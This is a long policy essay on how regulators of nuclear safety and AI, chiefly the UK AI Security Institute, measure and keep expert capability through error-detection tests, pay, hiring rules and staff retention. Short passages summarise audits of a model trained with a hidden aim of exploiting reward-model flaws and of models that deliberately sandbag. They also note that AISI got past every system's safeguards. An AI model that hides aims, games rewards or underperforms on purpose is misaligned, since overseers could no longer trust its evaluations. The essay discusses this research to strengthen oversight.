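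The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which the government appointed to find ways to speed up nuclear projects, published an interim report in 2025. In its response, ONR (2025) noted the taskforce's view that British regulators are widely regarded as experts in their field. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the taskforce still recommended in its final report that the separate regulator for defence nuclear safety be merged into ONR, partly to improve technical capability.

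ONR's assessment of itself has been less favourable. In July 2025 it classed the risk of "insufficient organisational capability" as increasing, according to a New Civil Engineer article reproduced in *Problems with Regulator*, a page on the website of the anti-nuclear campaign group Salisbury CND. A year later ONR described the risk as stable. By then it had introduced a new process for technical competence, updated its competency framework and begun to plan its future workforce, starting with operational inspection. The "stable" rating means that the risk did not grow during the year, but outsiders cannot tell from it how large the risk was.

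Nothing here suggests that ONR is incompetent, and its good reputation among people who deal with it is some evidence of competence. But reputation, self-assessment and lists of new processes cannot show how often its inspectors miss errors, which is what the public most needs to know.

### Why headcount and qualifications mislead

Headcounts are popular because they are easy to collect and compare, but they can badly misstate even a regulator's capacity. When the IAEA team visited, the Health and Safety Executive had five specialist radiation inspectors, two of them still in training. Another nine inspectors covered lower-risk radiation work, but each did only about ten radiation inspections a year because they also inspected other hazards. A headcount would show 14 radiation inspectors, although only three were fully competent specialists.

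Spending on training is no better as a measure of expertise. ONR spent £1.3 million on training and conferences in 2025/26, about 1.7% of what it spent on staff. Nobody could tell from this figure whether a new inspector would notice that a contractor had left out common cause failure.

Qualifications are more informative about individuals, but they usually show what people once knew, not how carefully they read. Medical journals have tested how carefully their expert reviewers read. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Sara Schroter, Nick Black and colleagues sent papers containing deliberate errors, nine of them major in each paper, to 607 reviewers for the British Medical Journal. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, and training made only a small difference.

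Nuclear inspectors might do much better than journal reviewers, who are unpaid volunteers with little time, but nobody knows how much better without a similar test of inspectors. The result for reviewers should also worry managers who plan to close a competence gap with a short course.

### The auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic test, in which investigators had to find out what was wrong with an AI model. Developers often train a model with a second system, called a reward model, that scores its answers. The researchers gave their model a hidden aim by teaching it about supposed flaws in reward models and training it to exploit those flaws. For example, the model added chocolate to unsuitable recipes because it had learned that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

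Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three had the model's internal parameters and training data, and all three discovered the hidden aim. They used several methods, including searching the training data, asking the model questions designed to make it reveal the aim, and examining its internal workings. The fourth team had no training data and could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not discover the aim.

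This is good evidence that skilled people can find a hidden aim when they have full access. It is weaker evidence about what happens with limited access, because only one team worked that way. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams failed, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with limited access. That team might also have been less skilled.

To separate the effects of skill and access, researchers would need to have each team investigate several models, some with full access and some without the training data, in random order. If every team did worse without the data, access would be the likely reason. If one team did worse than the others under both conditions, it would probably be less skilled. The experiment would be expensive because researchers would have to build a new flawed model for each round, but it would help a government decide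 whether its institute needs better staff or more legal power.

Access plausibly matters a great deal, since two of the winning teams' methods were impossible without it. AISI usually has to investigate the leading models without their training data, so its position is closer to that of the team that failed.

### Planted flaws in safety cases

An AI institute also has to judge documents. It could test its reviewers by planting errors in real or invented safety cases and counting how many they find. The errors might include an evaluation that the model could have recognised as a test, a conclusion about all users that rests on a trial with beginners, or a sample that is too small, as in the biological weapons study. Published experiments with planted errors mostly concern journal papers and computer code, and there seems to be no well-established test of this kind for AI safety cases.

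Suppose reviewers find 12 of 20 planted flaws. Their detection rate is 60%, but with so few flaws the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. Another institute that found 15 of 20 would not clearly be better. The testers would need more than 90 flaws to estimate the rate to within ten percentage points either way.

The flaws should also vary in kind, and some of the safety cases should be sound. A reviewer who objects to every paragraph will find all 20 flaws, but a regulator who relied on that reviewer would reject the sound cases too.

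Adding reviewers helps if they miss different flaws. If three people each find 60% of the flaws independently, at least one of them will find a given flaw about 94% of the time. But reviewers who all trained in the same laboratory may overlook the same things, just as two identical pumps may fail from the same cause. A planted-flaw test can reveal this because it records which flaws everyone missed, while a table of competences might show only that the institute has three experts.

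A test can also help estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose the testers plant the 20 flaws in a real safety case, and the reviewers find 12 of them along with six genuine errors. If genuine errors are as hard to find as planted ones, the reviewers found about 60% of both, so the document had about ten genuine errors and about four remain. The detection rate is uncertain, so the total could easily be anywhere from 7 to 17. The assumption that both kinds are equally hard to find is also doubtful, because testers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of.

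The test also has practical problems. Reviewers who know about it may read more carefully than usual, and someone must make sure every planted error is removed before anyone uses the document. Staff may resent being tested, particularly if managers use the scores to decide promotions. An institute could avoid some of these problems by publishing only a combined score for all its reviewers.

### What AI institutes publish

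AISI has published one study that comes close to such a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor, Sid Black and colleagues from AISI and other organisations had one team prepare five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. A second team tried to work out which ones, but could not do so reliably. Training the models on a single correct example restored the full performance of the underperforming ones, but it sometimes improved the honest ones as well, which could lead to false alarms.

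The study tested detection methods more than it tested AISI's staff, and five models are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely. Still, AISI put its name to a result that shows what its researchers could not do, and that result is more informative than the number of technical staff given on its website.

Neither AISI nor the EU AI Office appears to publish a detection rate for the people who review developers' safety reports. CAISSI is even less likely to produce one while it is not publishing its research. AISI mostly publishes results about models and their safeguards, which cannot show whether its own testers are still competent.

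The institutes could start with a small exchange in which each member of their international network writes a few flawed safety cases and sends them, mixed with some sound ones, to the others to assess. Testing laboratories in other fields already do something similar when they analyse samples whose contents only the organiser knows. The exchange would not require access to any company's models, and it would give the institutes an outside check on ratings they would otherwise have to give themselves.

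## Hiring against AI company salaries

An institute has to recruit people with the skills it lacks, and many of them could earn several times as much at the companies it examines. AISI pays its researchers far more than most civil servants earn and has special permission to hire some of them quickly, but it cannot come close to matching the companies' salaries.

### How AISI builds a salary

The AI Security Institute (AISI) advertises most of its technical posts at £65,000 to £145,000 a year. Its *Expression of Interest*, a job advert from August 2026, divides this range into five levels and splits each salary into a base salary and a technical allowance. AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, describes the allowance as part of normal pay, which staff can spend however they like. But AISI pays pension contributions only on the base salary, at 28.97%.

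Level 4 is a good example, because AISI expected to hire at that level when it advertised in spring 2026 for a team that studies whether models hide what they are doing, though an exceptional candidate might get Level 5. The job could include reviewing developers' safety cases. According to the advert, AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, scientists should be able to "poke holes in safety claims", which is a fair summary of what an intelligent customer does.

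On the August scale, someone at the top of Level 4 gets a base salary of £47,355 and an allowance of £47,645, for a total salary of £95,000. AISI's pension contribution is 28.97% of the base salary alone, or £13,719, which brings the package to £108,719. An applicant who calculates 28.97% of the full £95,000 would expect a contribution of £27,522, which is about £13,800 a year too high.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total salary | Pension contribution | Salary plus pension |
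|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,545 | £76,545–£86,545 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,719 | £98,719–£108,719 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,851 | £122,851–£132,851 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,613 | £146,613–£156,613 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,613 | £166,613 |

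Between the spring and August adverts, base pay at Level 4 rose 7%, from £44,195 to £47,355, but the total stayed at £85,000 to £95,000 because the allowance fell by the same £3,160. A Level 4 researcher would have gained £915 a year in pension contributions but no extra salary. If AISI keeps its totals fixed, inflation will gradually reduce their value.

### What the companies pay

In mid-2026 Anthropic was advertising for a research engineer in London to test safety techniques by trying to defeat them, which is close to what some AISI teams do. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists a salary of £260,000 to £370,000. The bottom of that range is £165,000 above the top of AISI's Level 4, and £115,000 above Level 7. After income tax and National Insurance, the £165,000 difference shrinks to about £84,000, which is still more than a Level 4 researcher's entire take-home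 pay.

The gap is probably growing. Earlier in the year Anthropic had listed the same job at £250,000 to £270,000, with equity on top.

But few people can choose freely between the two. Anthropic warned applicants that it was giving priority to its San Francisco teams and might not reply about the London job unless they were an unusually strong fit. Somebody without an offer from Anthropic might compare AISI with a university or with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. AISI pays well by the standards of British public research. The institute's October 2026 advert, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, offers £96,000 to £115,000, about the same as AISI's Level 5.

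AI companies also offer more in equity, meaning shares or rights to obtain them, than in salary. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 people, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported by Fore (2026) in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. In total, it came to nearly half of the company's revenue. A few very large awards to star researchers could raise the average well above what most employees receive.

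The figures for Anthropic are even larger but harder to interpret. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) multiplies the number of shares covered by employee awards in the company's prospectus by $83, the price at which Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November. The total averages $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees. EconoTimes cautions that the prospectus does not show how the awards are distributed, that some depend on staff staying longer, and that the calculation leaves out tax and the cost of exercising options.

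The options in that pool let employees buy shares at an average of $2.91, a price that dates from when Anthropic was worth far less. A new recruit in late 2026 could not expect such terms, so someone who chose AISI over Anthropic then did not give up $43.9 million. The people who gave up a fortune had turned Anthropic down years earlier. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded AISI and now chairs it, had invested in Anthropic early and sold his stake after joining the institute, to avoid a conflict of interest. He called the decision "expensive" but right. The New York Times reports that the company's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion by spring 2026.

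### Could a government match it?

The government could afford to match the salaries. AISI has a little over 100 technical staff, and paying 100 people an extra £165,000 each would cost £16.5 million a year before employer taxes. The government has put £360 million into the institute. The obstacle is more political than financial, because ministers would have to explain to nurses and the rest of the civil service why a mid-level researcher earns far more than the Prime Minister.

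A government can close the salary gap with AI companies if it wants to, but it has no substitute for their equity. Matching OpenAI's average equity award for 100 people would cost $150 million a year, and cash would still lack the main attraction of shares in a young company, which is the chance that they will multiply in value.

### American and European pay rules

In February 2026, CAISI, the American institute, was recruiting under its earlier name through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST's *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026) offered $121,785 to $197,200. The upper figure is the ceiling on most ordinary federal salaries. AISI's top level pays almost the same, about $195,000, but the American institute has to compete in a more expensive market. Many salaries at OpenAI start above $200,000 before counting any shares,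 so a scientist at the top of the federal range would earn less than a newcomer in one of those jobs.

NIST issued its notices under direct-hire authority, which the US government grants for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. An agency with this authority must still announce the job publicly, but it can skip the formal ranking of applicants and the preference for military veterans. This speeds up hiring but does not raise the salary.

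Other federal powers do affect pay, within limits. An agency can set special rates for a scarce occupation, but these generally stop at the same ceiling, so they help more with junior staff than with senior staff. It can also pay a recruitment bonus, normally up to 25% of basic pay for each year the person agrees to serve, for up to four years. On a salary of $197,200, the bonus would be at most $49,300 a year. An agency can also ask for permission to exceed the ceiling for a post it can show is critical.

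CAISI would need money to use any of these powers. Its funding for 2026 was about $10 million, which would pay about 50 scientists at the top of the range and leave nothing for computers or offices. If Congress raised the pay ceiling without raising the budget, the institute could pay each person more but hire fewer people. It has also looked beyond its own payroll. ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* describes a call for experts to join as employees, guest researchers or partners from non-profit organisations.

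The EU AI Office has less freedom over pay than AISI, because EU staff rules fix salaries by grade. When the European Commission began hiring technology specialists for the office in 2024, it advertised the posts for contract agents, temporary staff who can normally stay for at most six years. Their basic pay at graduate level runs from roughly €50,000 to €100,000 a year. Foreign recruits usually get a 16% allowance on top, and everyone pays an EU tax instead of national income tax, so the pay is worth more than it looks. But the scale has no equivalent of AISI's technical allowance, which can double a researcher's base salary.

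### Hiring without open competition

AI companies also hire faster than governments. In this field a successful candidate normally starts work one week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission regulates civil service recruitment in Britain, where the law generally requires departments to select people on merit through fair and open competition. A department that has to advertise a post, wait for applications and compare them all will often lose its best candidate before it can make an offer.

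Under section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act, the Commission can exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it or if the appointment is part of a government employment scheme. AISI approached the Commission in 2024. AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, argued in a business case that the team had to start work urgently and that nobody elsewhere in government had the specialised skills.

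The Commission responded by piloting "class approvals", which cover a group of appointments in advance. AISI does not have to argue for each person separately as long as the role and the method of recruitment meet agreed conditions. The first approvals covered only a small number of people. The Commission monitored how AISI used them and raised the department's allowance once it was satisfied with AISI's reporting. It has since extended the approach to other organisations.

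There are several safeguards. Candidates must pass several technical and behavioural interviews, and appointments are for a fixed period, so a hiring mistake does not last a whole career. AISI must also report on its use of the approvals. The Commission publishes the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2 and above, but that is director level in the senior civil service, well above an ordinary researcher. The public can therefore find out about exceptional appointments at the top of the institute, but generally not about those of the people who test the models.

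AISI can learn from interviews whether a candidate is good, but not whether someone better would have applied if it had advertised the job. An institute that recruits through people its staff already know will tend to hire from the same few laboratories and research programmes, and so to share their blind spots. AISI advertises many technical posts openly, which reduces this risk. Applicants for the spring 2026 job could expect up to six stages, including a technical assessment and interviews about their research and behaviour.

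American direct-hire authority is in some ways better designed than AISI's exception. It still requires public notice, so people the agency doesn't know can apply, and the agency can use it to fill permanent posts. AISI's exception allows more flexibility in how it finds people, but it can hire them only temporarily.

Security checks cause delays whatever the hiring route. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. However, some roles require security clearance, which usually depends on at least two years of recent residence in Britain, or ten or more for the highest level. A researcher who arrives from California may be able to start work on published models long before they can see secret intelligence about how terrorists use them.

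### What happened when regulators raised pay

Governments have raised the pay of technical regulators before, usually after a crisis. Hardly anyone has measured the results well.

After the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, the US Interior Department needed petroleum engineers to oversee offshore drilling, but oil companies paid them much more. Congress let the department pay engineers, geologists and geophysicists in the Gulf of Mexico up to 25% above the normal minimum. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the department was still struggling to hire and keep them. The department's onshore bureau had lost more than 20% of its petroleum engineers in a single year, compared with a federal average of 9.1%. Slow hiring added to the pay problem, as the department generally took more than 120 days to hire an engineer or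 inspector, against a federal target of 80.

Two years later the GAO found that the department had not evaluated whether its special rates and other incentives worked. A before-and-after comparison would have been misleading because the price of oil fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016, and oil companies laid off thousands of engineers. The regulator would probably have found recruits more easily even on the old pay. The department could have learned more by comparing the staff who got the special rate with similar staff who did not.

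American financial regulators have had greater and more lasting freedom over pay. Since 1989, several banking regulators have set their own pay scales outside the ordinary federal scale. The law requires them to keep their pay comparable with one another's, not with the banks'. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, got the same freedom only in January 2002. The GAO had found that about a third of the SEC's staff left between 1998 and 2000, and that its lawyers, accountants and examiners were leaving at more than twice the rate of their counterparts elsewhere in government.

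The timing again makes the effect of higher pay hard to judge, because the SEC's new pay arrived just after the technology boom collapsed, when private employers were less eager to hire. It is clearer that higher pay did not guarantee competence. Bernard Madoff ran an enormous investment fraud until he confessed in December 2008, almost seven years after the SEC got its freedom over pay. The SEC's inspector general found in 2009 that the agency had received six substantive complaints about him since 1992 and had examined him more than once, often with inexperienced staff who did not take basic steps to verify what he told them.

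The prospect of a raise on promotion may also make regulators work harder. In *Incentivizing Financial Regulators* (2021), Joseph Kalmenovitz matched the salaries of the SEC's enforcement lawyers from 2002 to 2017 with the cases they worked on. Lawyers who stood to gain more from a promotion took part in more enforcement, particularly against serious violations. The study covers the effort of lawyers already in the job, so it cannot show whether higher salaries would have attracted better ones. It suggests that a government should consider the pay increases between grades as well as the starting salary.

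The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had its new hiring powers for too short a time to tell whether they help it recruit. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 lets its chair directly appoint a limited number of exceptionally well-qualified people and pay them outside the usual scale. Less than a year later, President Trump ordered a reorganisation of the NRC, with staff cuts in some areas. In any comparison of recruitment before and after 2024, the effect of the new pay will be hard to separate from the effect of the reorganisation.

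Randomised experiments avoid these problems, although none has involved AI researchers or safety inspectors. In *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi studied recruitment of community development workers in Mexico. The programme advertised a monthly salary of 5,000 pesos at some randomly chosen sites and 3,750 at the others. The higher salary attracted applicants with higher IQ scores and previous earnings, who were no less interested in public service. It also raised the share of offers accepted by about 15 percentage points.

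In a study in Uganda, *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019), Erika Deserranno varied what candidates expected to earn in a new job promoting health in villages. Higher expected earnings attracted more applicants, but people thought the better-paid job did less good for the community, and some of the most socially motivated did not apply. Socially motivated recruits tended to stay longer and perform better.

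The two results are consistent if pay changes what people believe about an unfamiliar job. Candidates in Uganda had little other information. Someone who applies to AISI already knows what it does, and a salary of £145,000 instead of £95,000 is unlikely to make them think it is a profit-making company. The Mexican result is therefore probably the better guide, though a rise of a third would still leave AISI paying far less than Anthropic.

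### Why people join anyway

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has recruited people who could have earned much more elsewhere. Its website lists leaders who came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The New York Times reports that many staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies, and that some call their time in government a "tour of duty". Xander Davies, who leads one of its red teams, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

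The institute emphasises the work in its job adverts. It promises access to several companies' models before release, plenty of computing power, influence over governments, and freedom to do research without pressure to build a product. The access to models is hard for any company to copy, because AISI can compare the private reasoning records of different developers' models, and a researcher at one developer would not normally see its rivals' records.

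Two former leaders give their reasons for working at AISI on its careers page. Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist, found it motivating to do technical work alongside policy experts and civil servants, and Yarin Gal, the former research director, liked being "at the centre of the action". These statements may be sincere, but AISI chose them to attract recruits. There seems to be no published survey of its staff or of people who turned down its job offers, who would know best whether pay was the reason.

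Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI has effectively drawn top technical talent into government despite its lower salaries. They link to a Civil Service Commission article that explains how the hiring works and quotes people who are pleased with it, but doesn't give the number of offers or acceptances. AISI's work is better evidence, because the institute broke through the safeguards of every system it tested, which it would have been unlikely to do if it could not attract capable people.

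### Is the mission enough?

The best argument that what AISI offers is enough is that it needs only about 100 technical staff, while OpenAI and Anthropic together employ more than 9,000 people. AISI can fill its posts with an unusual minority who care more about the work than the money, even if nearly everyone else turns it down.

That argument is weaker for rare skills. Suppose that 5% of the people with any given skill would accept AISI's pay. AISI would have 100 candidates for a skill that 2,000 people have, but only two for a skill that 40 people have. If one of those two declined, the institute would have only one person with that skill. The rarest skills are likely to include experience of training the largest models, because only a few companies do it. The companies pay the most for people with this experience, and a reviewer of training records would most like to consult them.

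The companies also compete for idealists. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been asking job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reportedly worried that AI workers are putting money before mission. A researcher who wants to make AI safer can join a company that claims the same purpose and also become rich. AISI has to convince such researchers that the work is more valuable when done from outside the companies.

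AISI's appeal to recruits also depends on the AI companies, because access to their new models is one of the main reasons to work there. The September 2026 dispute threatened both that access and the tests that rely on it, and a long interruption could leave the institute with fewer recruits.

Lower pay also affects who can afford to take the job. Someone who is young or has already made money can accept it more easily than a mid-career engineer with children and a London mortgage. Hogarth, an investor, had a mortgage too and said the decision was not trivial. People who join out of concern about AI may also hold similar views. They could be excellent at finding dangers they already worry about and less good at noticing when their own tests exaggerate those dangers.

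A researcher hired under a class approval has a temporary job from the start, however devoted they are, so the fixed terms add to the turnover that critics can blame on mission-driven hiring. Some of that turnover would continue even if AISI doubled its salaries.

AISI need not raise everyone's pay equally. A biologist who can assess a study of weapons risk probably has no £260,000 offer from an AI company and might find £95,000 generous, while an engineer who has trained a leading model probably does have such an offer. AISI's published scale leaves little room to pay these two people differently, because it sets the allowance by level, with a range of only £10,000 within most levels. Raising all 100 technical staff to the bottom of Anthropic's range would cost £16.5 million a year, whereas paying an extra £165,000 each to the 20 people with the scarcest skills would cost £3.3 million.

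## Keeping staff and their knowledge

An institute that recruits good researchers will soon have to start replacing them. To keep its size steady, it must hire a number of people each year equal to its headcount divided by the average number of years they stay. A hypothetical institute with 100 experts would need to hire 50 people a year if they stayed two years on average, but only 20 if they stayed five.

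Short stays also leave the institute with less experienced staff. Suppose people leave at random at a constant rate, so that a veteran is as likely to resign next month as a newcomer. The share of staff with more than t years of service is then e^(−t/T), where T is the average stay in years. If the average stay is two years, 61% of staff have more than one year of service, compared with 82% if it is five years. The difference is larger for skills that take a long time to learn, because only 22% of staff have more than three years of service when the average stay is two years, compared with 55% when it is five.

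The risk is greatest for singletons, who are the only people with an essential skill. If staff stay two years on average, a singleton has a 39% chance of leaving within a year. If two people have the skill, the chance of losing both in that year is about 15%. But that calculation treats their departures as independent, like the contractor's two pumps. If the same company hires both of them, or they leave together to found a start-up, the second person provides little protection.

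Real departures are not random. AISI, for example, hires some of its staff for fixed periods. If everyone left exactly two years after arriving, half the staff would have more than a year of service and nobody would have more than two, whereas random departures with the same average stay would leave 37% with more than two. AISI also dates only from 2023, so it would be short of long-serving staff even if nobody resigned. There seems to be no published figure for how long its researchers stay, so outsiders cannot tell which of these cases it resembles.

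### Knowledge goes out of date

An institute can also lose expertise while keeping all its staff, because their knowledge goes out of date. In July 2026, members of the House of Lords asked what would happen to AISI after the government disbanded its parent department. Computer Weekly quotes one of them, Lionel Tarassenko, warning that a new department would need 12 months to get going, which was "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models". At that rate, someone who stays at an institute for five years will have to keep up with 15 generations of models.

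A statistician's reasons for distrusting a small sample will still be good in 2040, but the best way to get a particular model to perform a hacking task may stop working with the next release. David Deming and Kadeem Noray found signs that knowledge also goes out of date across the technical professions in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (2020). American graduates in subjects such as computer science and engineering start out earning much more than other graduates, but their advantage shrinks quickly, which the study attributes to new skills replacing the ones they learned. AI testing probably changes faster than most of the jobs in that study.

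Knowledge goes out of date, which complicates the case for long stays. Suppose recruits arrive from AI companies with fully up-to-date knowledge, and half of what is still current goes out of date every two years if they do nothing to renew it. If staff leave at random, the average share of their knowledge that is still current is 1/(1 + 0.35T), where T is again the average stay in years.

| Illustrative institute with 100 experts | Average stay of two years | Average stay of five years |
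|---|---|---|
| Hires needed each year | 50 | 20 |
| Staff in their first six months | 22 | 10 |
| Staff with more than one year of service | 61 | 82 |
| Staff with more than three years of service | 22 | 55 |
| Share of recruits' original knowledge still current | 59% | 37% |

The last row is a worst case, since people who test new models every month learn a lot from the work. Even so, an institute has to do more than persuade people to stay; it also has to give them work that keeps their knowledge current.

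### Research, tools and handovers

The AI Security Institute offers its staff five days a year for learning and development, plus money for courses and conferences. That is about 2% of a working year, which is not much time to keep up with three generations of models, so staff have to do most of their learning on the job.

This is one reason for an institute to do its own research. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, joined from Google DeepMind. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he writes that he expected to give up technical safety research for policy advice, because he thought most of the worthwhile research needed an AI company's models and resources. He now calls this "a bad take". He argues that companies' safety teams tend to work on a fairly narrow range of ideas, which leaves a lot for independent researchers to try. Irving was recruiting for AISI when he wrote this, but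 he concedes that some research is easiest inside a company, such as experiments that need large-scale training or full access to the internal workings of the newest models. AISI's staff are therefore most likely to fall behind on how companies train their models, because they cannot easily practise this themselves.

Evidence from other fields suggests that doing research in-house helps an organisation judge other people's work. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), partly from data on American manufacturers, that firms which do their own research are better at recognising and using discoveries made elsewhere. Research may also help an institute keep people on lower pay. Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) compared job offers that companies had made to the same biologists, and found that employers who let scientists publish tended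 to offer lower salaries. The biologists were evidently willing to give up some pay for this freedom, though probably not £165,000 a year.

Researchers also need computers. The AI Security Institute has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which it shares with other users. This access lets its staff run large experiments themselves instead of only reading about them.

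Shared tools can preserve some of what staff know after they leave. The AI Security Institute (AISI) built Inspect, a program for testing AI models, and made the code public. A test written in Inspect contains a set of problems, a procedure for the model to attempt them, and a rule for marking the answers. Inspect logs each run. A new employee can rerun a departed colleague's test and use it to compare this year's models with last year's. According to *Director AISI*, a job advert from June 2026, researchers around the world now use Inspect, so some recruits will already know how it works.

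Inspect's wide use is good evidence that it is useful, but not that AISI would still understand its own tests if the people who wrote them left. The code records how a test works but omits most of the reasons for its design. Rerunning the code also reproduces any flaws in the test, such as a way for models to cheat.

Written methods may not capture everything needed to repeat a process. In the 2000s the National Nuclear Security Administration tried to resume production of Fogbank, a secret material used in American nuclear weapons. The GAO reported in 2009 that the agency no longer knew how to make the material because it had kept few records in the 1980s and almost all the experts had retired or left. Better records might not have been enough. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* (2009), the original process had worked partly because of an impurity in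 one ingredient, which a modern cleaning step removed. The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have recorded its role.

Successors can pick up some unwritten knowledge by working alongside the person they replace. A one-month overlap for every new hire would take up the equivalent of about four full-time posts at the illustrative institute if people stay two years, and fewer than two if they stay five. Fixed terms make overlaps easier to arrange because managers know when each person will leave and can recruit a successor in time, whereas an unexpected resignation usually leaves no time for one.

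The best evidence that careful handovers work comes from hospitals. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014), by Amy Starmer, Nancy Spector and colleagues, reports that medical errors fell by 23% after nine hospitals introduced a standard way for doctors to hand over patients at the end of a shift. The study compared the hospitals before and after the change, with no control group, so something else could have contributed to the fall. A handover between shifts is also much simpler than one between safety researchers, which may need to cover two years of failed experiments.

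An institute can also spread its knowledge to people outside it. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that training developed at AISI has reached more than 400 civil servants. Officials who understand test results are more useful to AISI, and they remain in government when the testers leave. But attendance figures don't measure how much anyone learned, and training did little to help the medical journals' reviewers find planted errors.

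### CAISSI since 2025

The American institute shows how quickly an organisation can lose its leaders and public record. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

In April 2026 the centre hired a new director and the administration fired him within days, according to ABC News. Around the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after roughly three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).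 The head of NIST, the centre's parent body, has been doubling as acting director.

The centre then stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and by August members of Congress were asking why. By October its name had changed a second time, to CAISSI.

On 12 October Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

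There is a reasonable argument for moving CAISSI closer to the president. A testing centre achieves little if its findings stay in the Commerce Department, and the engineers whom FAA managers overruled would have welcomed direct access to senior officials. Supporters also think the move could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. AISI has benefited from being close to power. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI for about a year, and AISI lists the backing of the prime minister's office among its resources.

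Critics worry that politicians will alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. CAISSI has increased that risk by ceasing to publish, because outsiders can no longer compare its findings with what the White House announces. AISI also keeps many results private, but it has published unwelcome findings while working closely with ministers, so an institute can have influence without giving up its public reports. CAISSI also loses one of the few attractions it can offer researchers in place of a company salary if they cannot publish.

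CAISSI's influence had grown, but in November its budget was still $10 million a year. In June the House science committee had unanimously approved a bill to establish the centre in law, with $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call reports that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. He also proposed, then withdrew, an amendment to remove a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

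The bill would only authorise the money, so Congress would still have to provide it each year. Putting the centre into law would make it harder for a president to abolish, which might reassure someone considering a move to Washington to work there. A president could still fire its director. The bill would also rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to start again.

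### AISI's budget, headcount and leaders

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has roughly nine times the annual funding of the American centre, CAISI. AISI gives its funding as £66 million per financial year, or about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used, while CAISI would receive roughly $10 million in 2026. The Associated Press gives a similar ratio of eight times. Comparisons between the two institutes often mix annual and total funding. The New York Times, for example, compared CAISI's 2026 funding with AISI's total of £360 million over several years, which makes AISI look almost 50 times as well funded.

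The gap may soon widen. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI in October. That would raise its annual budget by about 60% if spread over three years, or about 36% if spread over five.

Published figures for AISI's headcount also conflict. The best source for mid-2026 is AISI's own June advert for a director, which gives about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in May 2026, probably because it counted only technical staff. A figure of about 250 also circulates, which could reflect later growth or a broader definition of staff.

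| | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | £66 million (about $88 million), before its share of the extra £120 million | Up to $10 million in 2026 |
| Director | Henry de Zoete, appointed August 2026 | No permanent director since July 2026 |
| Public reports | Still publishing in autumn 2026 | Stopped by August 2026 |

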